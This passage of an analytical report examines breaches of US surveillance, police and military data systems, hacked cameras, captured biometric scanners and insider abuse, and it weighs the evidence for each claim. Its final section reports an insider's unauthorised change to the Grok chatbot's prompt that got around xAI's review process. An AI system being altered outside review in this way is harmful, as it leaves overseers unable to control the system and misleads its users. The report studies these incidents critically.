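It is also unclear whether the hackers used the wiretap facility to listen to anyone. They targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign, and Nextgov/FCW attributes this to their access to interception systems. The FBI and CISA listed the wiretap access and the breach of private communications separately, and did not say how the hackers had reached those communications. Someone with enough control of a telephone network might be able to reach them without the wiretap facility. Neuberger said that at one company a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers,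 the devices that direct traffic through a network.

Critics of built-in wiretapping often cite Salt Typhoon as proof that they were right, and they have a good case for one of the three losses, the list of people the government was monitoring. A telephone company has such a list because it has a wiretap facility. Anyone who breaks into the company can look for the list, including the foreign intelligence service that the government is trying to catch. The company keeps call records for billing with or without a wiretap facility, so the hackers could have stolen those anyway.

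### The FBI's surveillance records

On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores data the bureau receives from telephone companies. Security Boulevard identified it as the Digital Collection System Network. In a notice to Congress that the Associated Press obtained, the FBI said the system was unclassified and contained personal information about the subjects of its investigations and the results of legal orders, including pen register and trap-and-trace orders.

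A pen register records the numbers a phone calls, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. Neither captures what anyone says. US law makes both easier to obtain than a wiretap, because investigators need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. The records can therefore cover people the FBI has barely begun to suspect, along with everyone who phoned them.

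An FBI spokesperson confirmed on the record "anomalous activity on an unclassified network", and said that the access came through a third party and that the breach was a "major incident" under federal law. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) confirms the February date and the kinds of data, citing a Justice Department notice that its reporters reviewed. The FBI has not publicly named the third party. In its earlier notice, the FBI said that the hacker had used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, but that provider may or may not be the third party.

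An agency that labels a breach a "major incident" must notify Congress quickly. The label covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the public, among other things, so it shows how seriously the government took this breach but not what the hacker did.

Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, which is the most damaging detail reported. A foreign intelligence service could search for the numbers its own officers and agents use. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official now at the security company Trellix, said a service could use such data to decide which contacts to cut off or bring home. The data would be less useful to a criminal who wanted to blackmail strangers, because a phone number does not necessarily identify its user.

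Suspicion of China also comes from unnamed sources, cited in *The Wall Street Journal*, and Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a definite link. Two senior members of the House Homeland Security Committee, one from each party, responded to the news with statements about Chinese hacking, but the FBI spokesperson named no country. The choice of target is weak evidence about who did it, because a list of people under FBI surveillance would be very useful to Chinese intelligence and almost as useful to Russian intelligence.

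Some commentators blamed staff cuts. Damon Small, a board member at the security company Xcape, called the breach a "textbook example" of what happens when experienced people leave. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, dismissed almost two dozen employees, many of them in cyber and counter-intelligence, days before the war with Iran began on February 28. Those dismissals probably came too late to explain a break-in that the FBI had noticed by February 17, though earlier departures may have contributed.

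In August 2026 hackers attacked another system that held information about targets of investigations, at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) describes it as a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock or steal data and demand payment. The bureau called this a major incident too. Some of the targets would presumably pay to learn that they were under investigation, so the information could be valuable even to criminals who may have no interest in counter-intelligence.

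### The CIA's open-source analysis system

Three more incidents became public within a week in November 2026. On November 24, *The New York Times* reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts use the system to search news, social media, satellite images and purchased data for intelligence. It is probably the system in this section most like the analytical part of an AI surveillance system, although the public reports don't say which AI models it uses, if any.

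No named official has confirmed the breach. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), a CyberScoop story, relies on a source who said that the exposure was limited and had not touched classified networks. The CIA declined to comment to CyberScoop. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) relies on one source for the breach and another who said that the disruption was over. An unnamed CIA official told the *Washington Examiner* much the same, according to *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), an Inquisitr roundup written with AI tools. These accounts agree that classified systems were unaffected, but they all come from anonymous sources, some of whom work for the agencies concerned.

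The hackers' identity and the material they took are unknown. *The New York Times* also reported that the hackers had used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for cyberattacks (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform*). If so, the tool does little to identify them, because anyone can download it.

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that a system full of public information is valuable to an adversary because it shows what the agencies do with that information. Someone who knows what analysts search for and which topics they track, he said, can work out US intelligence priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file".

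Suppose an analyst who normally covers a whole coastline starts requesting images of one shipyard every morning. An intruder who can read the queries learns that something there has attracted attention, and roughly when. If the shipyard's owner had just moved a secret project there, it would know the move was no longer secret and might start looking for an informant. If nobody ever searches for the shipyard, the owner has some reason to think the secret is safe, although analysts might be following it on a classified system instead.

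The order of an analyst's queries can reveal more than any single query. If an analyst looks up a company, then its director, then the director's flights, an intruder who sees those queries could infer the analyst's reasoning. Systems that let analysts question a language model may make this easier, because a question in ordinary English often includes the reason for asking. Query logs from a targeting system such as Maven could likewise reveal which places the military is considering striking, and why.

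Bernstein was describing what an intruder could learn from such a system. No public report establishes that the hackers saw any queries, and they may have accessed only the news articles and images.

### The FBI's police database

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database that American police forces use to share records of wanted people, missing people, stolen property and suspected terrorists. CNN reported on November 20, 2026, that the FBI was investigating a break-in at the database. Greig reports that sources dated the attack to the previous day. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) reports that the Associated Press confirmed the story through one anonymous source and that the FBI declined to comment.

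Officials have since confirmed the incident but have released few details. President Trump told Fox News that it was "not good". At a news conference on November 24, Patel said that an investigation was under way but would not say who was responsible or what they had obtained, according to Starks (2026), in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*. The breach may have been small, since hackers can get into the NCIC without reaching or stealing the whole database, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*.

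It is also unclear whether the NCIC breach was related to the one at the CIA. Fox News reported that the CIA, ODNI and FBI were breached on the same day, while some of CNN's sources thought the CIA and NCIC incidents were unconnected. Several reports called the NCIC breach the FBI's second of the year or of recent months, after the September theft of staff data. Counting the February breach of the surveillance system, it was at least the FBI's third of 2026.

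Police officers use the NCIC during traffic stops to check whether a driver is wanted or a car is stolen, so a false record could have consequences within minutes. But according to an FBI overview that Sabin cites, an NCIC record alone does not give an officer probable cause to act, and the officer must first verify it with the agency that entered it. If a hacker added a false warrant, the police force named on it should say it never issued one.

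This check helps protect innocent people from false entries, but it works only when a search produces a record. If a hacker deleted a real warrant, the officer would find nothing to verify and let the driver go. Nobody has reported either kind of tampering.

### The Air Force's Cloud One

Of these cases, the break-in at Cloud One came closest to a weapons or targeting system. The US Air Force runs scores of applications on Cloud One, a computing platform that uses servers from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. One application, Cloud-Based Command and Control, combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America. Another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

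Three anonymous people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform. Reuters broke the story on November 27, 2026, and The Straits Times ran it as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Two of the people said that staff had discovered the breach in the previous month or so while upgrading the platform. One source said that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software that coordinates the rest of the platform. In theory, someone with this access could check which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had done so, who they were or whether they had stolen anything.

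The Air Force said only that it does not comment on the security of particular systems. An Associated Press story the next day, published by KSL as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, gave a much milder account. One anonymous person called the breach a "minor nuisance" that had affected no classified or mission-critical systems, and dated it to early 2026. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) adds that the White House's national security and homeland security councils were involved in the investigation.

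The dates in the two accounts are compatible. If hackers got in early in the year and staff found them only in the autumn, the hackers may have had access for months. The accounts differ more on how serious the breach was. Reuters has the stronger evidence, because its five sources described specific consequences: the Air Force had stopped moving applications to the platform, some users had lost administrator rights, and investigators had called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. This is a large response for a nuisance, but an organisation may reasonably react this way before it knows how far an intruder got. The hackers could have reached the control plane without opening any application, and there is no public report that they got into the air-defence application.

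The response also left Air Force staff unable to fix newly disclosed flaws in their software, because the service blocked updates to applications already on Cloud One, according to The Straits Times. That same month, one of the National Security Agency's classified internal networks went down for several days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that a failed software update appeared to be the cause, not an attack, Inquisitr reported. Starks nevertheless counted the NSA among the agencies that intruders had hit, so lists of these incidents may include outages that intruders did not cause.

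### Whether anyone altered the records

Public accounts of the FBI, CIA and Cloud One cases describe what hackers may have seen or stolen. They don't establish whether anyone changed a record, and the agencies themselves may find it hard to tell. An investigator can sometimes tell from network traffic that data left a system. To find a changed record, the investigator needs a reliable earlier copy to compare it with. Choosing that copy requires knowing when the intruder arrived. If hackers were in Cloud One from early 2026, a backup from that summer could contain their changes too.

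Legitimate changes make it harder to detect tampering by comparing copies of a database. Police forces across the United States add and remove NCIC records every day, so two copies from different days will always differ. An intruder with a valid account could make a change that looks like an ordinary edit. The logs should record who made it, but an intruder with enough control may be able to interfere with them. In Athens, the rogue software hid itself from the commands that Vodafone's engineers would normally have used to check what their exchanges were doing.

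Official descriptions of a breach may not show whether anyone altered data. Under the government's guidance, a breach can count as a major incident if someone has read, copied, changed or deleted the personal data of at least 100,000 people without permission, so the label alone does not show which of these happened. When officials say that a breach did not affect classified systems, someone may still have altered unclassified records.

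An agency that does find changes may also have reasons to keep quiet. The hackers would learn from a public announcement which of their changes investigators had found and which they had missed. If the records came from a surveillance system, defence lawyers could use the announcement to challenge evidence in court.

Spying is still a more likely explanation than sabotage for most of these break-ins. An intelligence service secretly reading a list of surveillance targets wants to keep its access, and every change it makes to the system adds to the risk of discovery. The Athens intruders lost their access after a faulty update to their own software. A service might take that risk to remove one important agent from a watch list, or in the first hours of a war, when it no longer needs the access to last.

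## Cameras, biometric devices and battlefield apps used against their owners

A street camera can show where a person is right now, and a soldier can use a fingerprint scanner to identify someone at a checkpoint. A list of wiretapped numbers, by contrast, is useful to a spy service only once someone has worked out whose numbers they are. In several cases since 2014, officials, companies or journalists have claimed that an enemy used data from a camera, scanner or similar device to hurt or kill someone. Evidence for such a claim has to show that the attackers had the data and used it to find the victim. It should also give some reason to think that they would not have found the victim anyway, which is usually the hardest part.

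### An FBI official in Mexico City

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against the drug lord known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. According to this person, the hacker had watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest", including the FBI's assistant legal attaché, who was posted there. The hacker had used the attaché's phone number to get the phone's location and call records. The FBI said that the hacker had also used Mexico City's cameras to follow the attaché around the city and identify the people the attaché met. The case agent said that the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

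The story comes from DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), a partly blacked-out report by the US Justice Department's inspector general. The auditors were checking how well the FBI protects itself against what it calls ubiquitous technical surveillance, the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. They did not investigate the killings; the FBI gave them the case as an example. The cartel contact is the source for the phone data, the FBI for the cameras, and a single agent for the deaths. The public version names no victims and gives no number of deaths. In an appendix, the auditors wrote that the cartel used the information to "intimidate and/or kill" people, which, read literally, leaves open whether anyone died.

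It is also unclear how the hacker got the data. Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) originally had "hacked phones" in its headline, and Reuters issued a correction. The hacker may have broken into the city's camera system or had help from someone who worked there.

It is fairly likely that the cartel killed people after identifying them as contacts of the attaché, because the FBI had little reason to invent a failure of its own and a case agent would probably know if sources had died. It is less certain that the cartel needed the cameras, because the call records alone might have given away some of the same people. In another example from the audit, which involved no hacker, the head of a crime family suspected an employee of informing and searched the employee's call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

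Some officials at the FBI and the CIA told the auditors that this kind of surveillance was an "existential" threat. The FBI responded slowly. After the inspector general warned it in December 2022, it set up a team of senior officials to find its weak points, but the team documented only a single page of general analysis. The counterintelligence division had already studied in far more detail how an ordinary case could be exposed. The FBI later told the inspector general that the page was only an outline, and it matched each weakness in the older study to a planned measure or an accepted risk. The Justice Department turned down two requests for money to expand advanced training.

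### The Tehran traffic cameras

Iran's government installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in the city. Two days later, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Israel had gained access to the traffic cameras years earlier. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, The Times of Israel, 2026) summarised the report. According to that account, one camera happened to show where Khamenei's bodyguards parked, and Israeli intelligence used the cameras to build files on the guards' home addresses, their working hours and the person each one protected.

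Two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it, gave the Associated Press a similar account (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). Both mentioned the parked cars and described the cameras as one source of intelligence among several. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the agency's questions. A senior Israeli defence official went further, telling the US broadcaster NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that the warplanes had located Khamenei thanks to the hacked cameras. NPR said it had not independently confirmed the *Financial Times* report of how Israel combined the footage with other data.

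This is more sourcing than most secret operations get, but the sources are anonymous, so nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether the same few people spoke to several outlets. Israeli officials also have reasons to talk up the cameras, because the story frightens Iran's remaining leaders and may draw attention away from human agents. The official who spoke to NPR was describing tricks the military had used to mislead Iran before the war at the time.

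The evidence that somebody had access to the cameras is better, because some of it comes from Iran. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said publicly that all the cameras at the city's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". Three months earlier, during a 12-day war, Israel had bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured the president, Masoud Pezeshkian. Kang and Mednick report that Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary both said Israel had used the cameras to track the meeting. The agreement between the two sides is some evidence that it did, although each may have been repeating the other's claim.

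It is harder to establish how much the cameras contributed to Khamenei's death. He died at his residence, whose location was no secret, so the attackers mainly needed to know when he would be there and with whom. Accounts of how they learned this are hard to reconcile. According to Berman, *The New York Times* credited the CIA with discovering that Khamenei and other leaders would be in the compound on Saturday morning, and said the allies had postponed an attack planned for Friday night. An Associated Press source said instead that they had brought the operation forward. Israeli officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) credited Israel with learning that the leaders had moved an evening meeting to the morning.

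*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) explains that, according to the *Financial Times*, Israel used the cameras and the mobile phone networks, which it had also penetrated, to confirm that the meeting was going ahead. This seems their most plausible role. Amit Assa, a former officer in Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that seeing a person's face on a screen helps a commander decide to strike. But Israel had other ways of following Khamenei. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the intelligence services had monitored his gatherings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and had raised the possibility of striking them before the June 2025 war. The CIA also had a human source. It is hard to argue that Khamenei would have survived if Tehran's cameras had been secure.

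Israeli officials described a new, classified AI platform that searches data from street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to leaders' movements. Raz Zimmt, a former member of Unit 8200 and other Israeli military units, said that these advances let Israel use data "that was always available but was previously impossible to process". The officials gave no error rate and did not explain how the platform works. In early March Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of members of the assembly that chooses the supreme leader, but they had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official said that the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the members, so it is unclear whether the strike was an intelligence failure.

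Such cameras also quickly lose their value once a war begins, because Israel used them to learn people's routines, which bombing disrupts. Uren notes that Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack, and suggests that a very successful hacking campaign may push its victim into drastic measures that end the campaign.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who had left the compound minutes before the explosion, acknowledged in July 2026 that the intelligence breach behind the killing was still open, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הייתי שם* (2026). He said Israel knew in real time where the most senior officials were and when they met. A tapped phone or an informant could explain that just as well as a camera. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services reportedly switched off a video surveillance system meant to protect their own leadership, according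 to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. If so, they took the danger seriously, but they may have had no better evidence than anyone else.

### Hacked cameras in Israel

The security professionals' association ASIS reports a similar case in Israel. Yossi Karadi, head of the country's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iranian forces took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before hitting the building with a ballistic missile in June 2025. Iran could have used the camera to see where the missile landed and correct the next shot, though it would not have needed one to find such a well-known institute. The security company Check Point Research suggests damage assessment as one purpose of such break-ins. The break-in and the strike were probably connected, given their timing, but the timing does not show that the camera made the strike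 more destructive.

Moving targets are different because nobody can look up their position in advance. Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026) reports that hackers broke into more than 250 security cameras in Israel within a year, in a suspected Iranian spying operation. The cyber directorate confirmed that one of them, in a chicken coop in the north, had exposed the movements of security forces. Some of the others were near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). Israeli media have also reported that Hamas used hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its attack of October 7, 2023. The deaths in that attack are not in doubt, but the cameras were at most one aid to a large armed force.

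An army can secure its own sensors, but it has much less control over private ones that happen to overlook its roads, such as a camera installed in a chicken coop, presumably to watch the chickens.

### The biometric devices left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, they reportedly captured some of the US military's Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE), portable scanners that troops had used to record people's irises, fingerprints and faces. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan* attributes the report to several US military personnel who spoke to The Intercept.

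Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, gives the best account of what the scanners held. Two members of the US military told the organisation that both generations of the device could store at least several thousand profiles. These profiles showed which US agency an Afghan worked for. Someone with a working scanner could therefore go door to door looking for the Americans' local staff without access to a central database.

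An Army special operations veteran doubted the Taliban could access the data on their own, but thought Pakistan might help them. Human Rights Watch also looked into the larger databases that foreign governments and institutions had funded or helped build, and got mixed answers about who controlled them.

| System | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| US military biometric database | Irises, fingerprints and photographs; at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Captured scanners reportedly gave access to some of the data |
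| Afghan biometric database of soldiers, police and suspects | Irises, fingerprints and photographs | Unknown |
| Army and police pay system | Addresses, relatives and two character witnesses for each person, as well as biometrics | Disputed: one former official said the Taliban had access; a former adviser relayed staff accounts that they lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US had removed the servers |
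| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | A former official said that the Taliban had "everything"; not verified |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and cars | Judges believed that the Taliban had it; not verified |

The clearest evidence that the Taliban tried to use the equipment comes from a former military commander whom they detained for 12 days in November 2021. They scanned the commander's irises with a HIIDE device, which the commander recognised from military training, and took fingerprints. They said they would kill the commander if the scan confirmed a military past. The scan produced no match, and they let the commander go.

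This testimony supports the claim that the Taliban had a scanner and wanted to use it to select people to kill. It also tentatively suggests that the scanner was not connected to a full set of army records, because a former commander should have been in them. However, the commander may never have enrolled, or the scan may have failed.

Some Afghan judges had more direct reasons to suspect the databases. One judge, known for work against domestic violence, fled before Taliban members came to her home, and they then went to her mother's house. She said that only the Supreme Court's system had her mother's address. Judges also shared a message about a colleague in Bamiyan whom officials had arrested at a passport office, and members of their online group said that fingerprints had identified the colleague. Neither account proves that the Taliban used the databases, because neighbours could have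 pointed out the mother's house and the Bamiyan story reached Human Rights Watch at third hand.

Human Rights Watch had separately documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between August 15 and October 31, 2021, but it did not trace these cases to biometric data. The released commander had seen Taliban fighters at checkpoints checking people against lists of names and photographs, which can be done without a scanner. The Taliban had several ways to find the same person, as with the leaked British list of Afghan applicants.

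Older reports connect biometrics with deaths more directly. In 2016 and 2017, local journalists wrote that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, used biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces and executed them. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* says it is unclear where the Taliban got the data. These killings came years before the American withdrawal, so the scanners captured in 2021 cannot explain them, but the reports make it more plausible that the Taliban would have known how to use those scanners.

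Later writers have often been more certain than this evidence allows. Human Rights Watch reported doubts about whether the Taliban controlled the government's payroll data and did not know whether they controlled the army and police biometrics, although its headline and opening lines were stronger than these findings. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* says Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Taliban controlled both. Thompson's *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* cites unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the projects who say the Taliban got into databases of personal information. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* is closer to what Human Rights Watch established, and calls Taliban access "far from clear".

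### The Ukrainian artillery app

Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote an Android app that helped gun crews aim the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. It cut the time to process targeting data from minutes to under 15 seconds, and Sherstyuk said that more than 9,000 artillery personnel used it. In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike announced that Fancy Bear, a hacking group it associates with Russian military intelligence, had spread an infected copy of the app on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. The malware could collect communications and rough location data from a phone. CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016) says this might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

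To support the idea, CrowdStrike wrote that Ukraine had lost over 80 percent of its D-30s in two years of war, the highest share of any artillery piece in its arsenal. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the company, told *The Washington Post* that the hackers were "helping the Russian military kill Ukrainian army personnel".

The figure came from a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea, who had taken it from the yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London defence institute. CrowdStrike had not checked it with the institute. When the US broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) did so in February 2017, the IISS replied that it had never attributed the decline to combat. Its researchers had revised their estimates and moved some units to the airborne forces in their tables, and most of the reduction predated the war, as VOA's *Think Tank* reports.

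Sherstyuk called CrowdStrike's report "delusional" and said the company had never contacted him. Ukraine's defence ministry said artillery losses were several times smaller than the company claimed and had nothing to do with hacking. Both had an interest in denying the hack, since Sherstyuk had written the app and the ministry's soldiers still relied on it. Pavlo Narozhnyy, an adviser to the military, accepted that an infection was possible in theory but thought someone would have noticed.

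On March 23, 2017, CrowdStrike revised its report to say that Ukraine had lost 15 to 20 percent of its pre-war D-30s in combat. This figure came from an IISS researcher and excluded the guns Russia captured from a naval infantry battalion in Crimea. The original figure of 80 percent was therefore at least four times too high, much as the ministry had said. According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), the company also deleted its statement that the malware might have contributed to the losses. It still maintained that Fancy Bear had infected the app. CrowdStrike put the correction at the top of its original web post but left the 80 percent figure further down.

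CrowdStrike had analysed an infected file, so it had some evidence for its claim about the malware from the start. Its claim about destroyed guns depended on a statistic that would have proved little even if correct. Howitzers can also be lost because enemy drones spot them, their crews abandon them or they are close to the front. To show that the app made a difference, someone would have had to compare the losses of gun crews with infected phones to those of similar crews with uninfected phones.

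The location data was also rough. CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units*, an entry in a law database from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, notes that Russian-backed units had to use drones to find the guns' exact positions. It adds that data from the app might still have made attacks more frequent and more precise. There is no public count of guns or soldiers lost because of that data.

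### How far the evidence reaches

The Mexico City case is the strongest evidence that stolen surveillance data led to deaths, because the claim comes from an agent of the organisation that failed to protect its contacts. But it is one person's judgement about victims whom the public cannot identify. In Tehran, the death is certain and cameras were probably used, but Israel had so much other intelligence that the cameras may have made no difference. In Afghanistan, there is credible testimony that the Taliban tried to use a captured scanner to choose whom to kill, though the one well-described attempt failed. In Ukraine, there is evidence that an app was infected, but no reliable evidence that this led to a casualty.

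As with merged personnel files, it is hard to tell which source a result from Israel's AI platform depended on, and this may be true even for the platform's operators. They could rerun the analysis without the camera footage to see whether it still placed Khamenei in the compound, but they would have little reason to publish the answer. Iran cannot run that test, so it cannot know whether securing its cameras would protect the next leader or only remove one of several ways to find him.

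## Insiders with legitimate access

The hackers who watched people in Mexico City and Tehran had to find a way into someone else's cameras, but an insider already has a working login. Insiders have used their access to leak or sell secrets, spy on people they know and change how a system behaves. How soon anyone notices depends largely on the traces each act leaves.

### Jack Teixeira's leaks

Jack Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained classified computers for an intelligence unit. The job gave him a top secret clearance and an account on a network where US agencies share some of their most sensitive reports. He needed the account to keep the computers running but had no reason to read the reports. But he ran hundreds of searches for classified documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in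 Prison*, and posted what he found on Discord, a chat platform.

Prosecutors date the first posts to about January 2022, and the FBI arrested Teixeira about 15 months later, on April 13, 2023. The Boston broadcaster GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reports that by then the documents had spread from the chat group to other sites and then to pro-Russian military bloggers. The network had presumably recorded his searches, since investigators could later count them, but nobody acted on the records in time.

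The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four earlier incidents that Teixeira's colleagues noticed. In the summer of 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports. In September, a colleague saw him copying from a report onto a sticky note. The unit told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he shredded it. In October, he answered questions at a briefing with what seemed to be top secret information. In January 2023, after two orders to stop, he was reading intelligence again.

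Three people knew they had to report these incidents and deliberately did not. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". After the January incident, the security office received only a much milder version of events. The inspector general thought a full report could have ended the leaks several months earlier. That seems reasonable, since the sticky note incident came seven months before the arrest.

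The unit had also made this kind of reading look normal. It encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, and some people believed that anyone with a clearance and a login was allowed to read anything on the network. Night staff could spend hours alone and print as much as they liked. The same confusion about what staff may read could arise with any targeting system that pools data, because the people who maintain it need access to the machines but seldom need to know the targets.

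A federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in November 2024. A court-martial later added a dishonourable discharge but no more jail time, according to CBS News' *Jack Teixeira, who leaked Pentagon documents, pleads guilty to obstructing justice*. The Air National Guard also disciplined 15 people for neglecting their duties.

### Peter Williams's sale of hacking tools

Prosecutors said Teixeira wanted to impress friends online. A leaker with that motive needs an audience, while someone who sells secrets wants as few people as possible to know.

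Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a phone or computer. Lawfare reports that Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Over three years from 2022, he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government.

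Williams signed written contracts with the broker, including for follow-on support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he reportedly received about $1.3 million of it. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker.

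He kept stealing for about three years, but the department has not explained in its announcements how investigators found him, so the time to detection is uncertain. His seniority may have helped him, since a general manager has an obvious reason to handle a company's most valuable products and fewer superiors to ask why.

The chief federal prosecutor in Washington said the tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices", but there is no public account of what the buyer did with them. A buyer could also study the tools to learn how American agencies break into phones, then protect its own.

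### NSA staff who spied on people they knew

In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) how often its staff had deliberately misused their surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of 12 proven cases since the start of 2003. The people involved could search intercepted communications or order the collection of new ones, and most had looked up a spouse, partner or former partner.

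| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| The person admitted it, or a polygraph examination revealed it | 5 | From under a year to about seven years, where the letter gives dates |
| An audit of search records found it | 4 | Four days in one case; within the same year in the others |
| A woman suspected that the employee was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years |
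| The letter does not say | 2 | Unclear |

One employee looked up his foreign girlfriend's phone number in 2004 and admitted it in 2011, before a routine polygraph. He had also tried his own home number, but the system blocked that search because the number belonged to an American. The software could restrict searches based on whose number it was, but it could not detect why he was searching.

Audits caught some misuse quickly, but not all of it. A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another employee monitored nine women's phone numbers for about five years. This came out only because one woman told a colleague about her suspicions.

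Seven of the 12 retired or resigned before any discipline took effect, and the rest received penalties such as a reprimand, a demotion or the loss of access. *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel, observed that the Justice Department had prosecuted none of them.

In 2018 the inspector general's first unclassified report to Congress described improper searches of Americans' data and "many instances of noncompliance" with rules for securing the agency's systems, according to the privacy group EPIC's *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (2018). Improper searches can be mistakes, so they don't all belong with the 12 deliberate cases.

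### The changes to Grok's instructions

Insiders can breach a system's secrecy by leaking, selling or snooping on data, and they can also damage its integrity by changing how it behaves. The clearest public example of such a change to an AI system involved a consumer chatbot.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions xAI gives the model, at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a company statement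 that its review process for such changes "was circumvented".

Users noticed the change within hours, far sooner than anyone caught Teixeira or Williams. xAI reversed it, published Grok's prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. It did not name the person responsible or say what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Whatever xAI did after that first change did not prevent another within three months.

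Only xAI has said who was to blame, and it had an interest in calling an embarrassing change unauthorised. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee acted alone or followed an instruction that the company later disowned.

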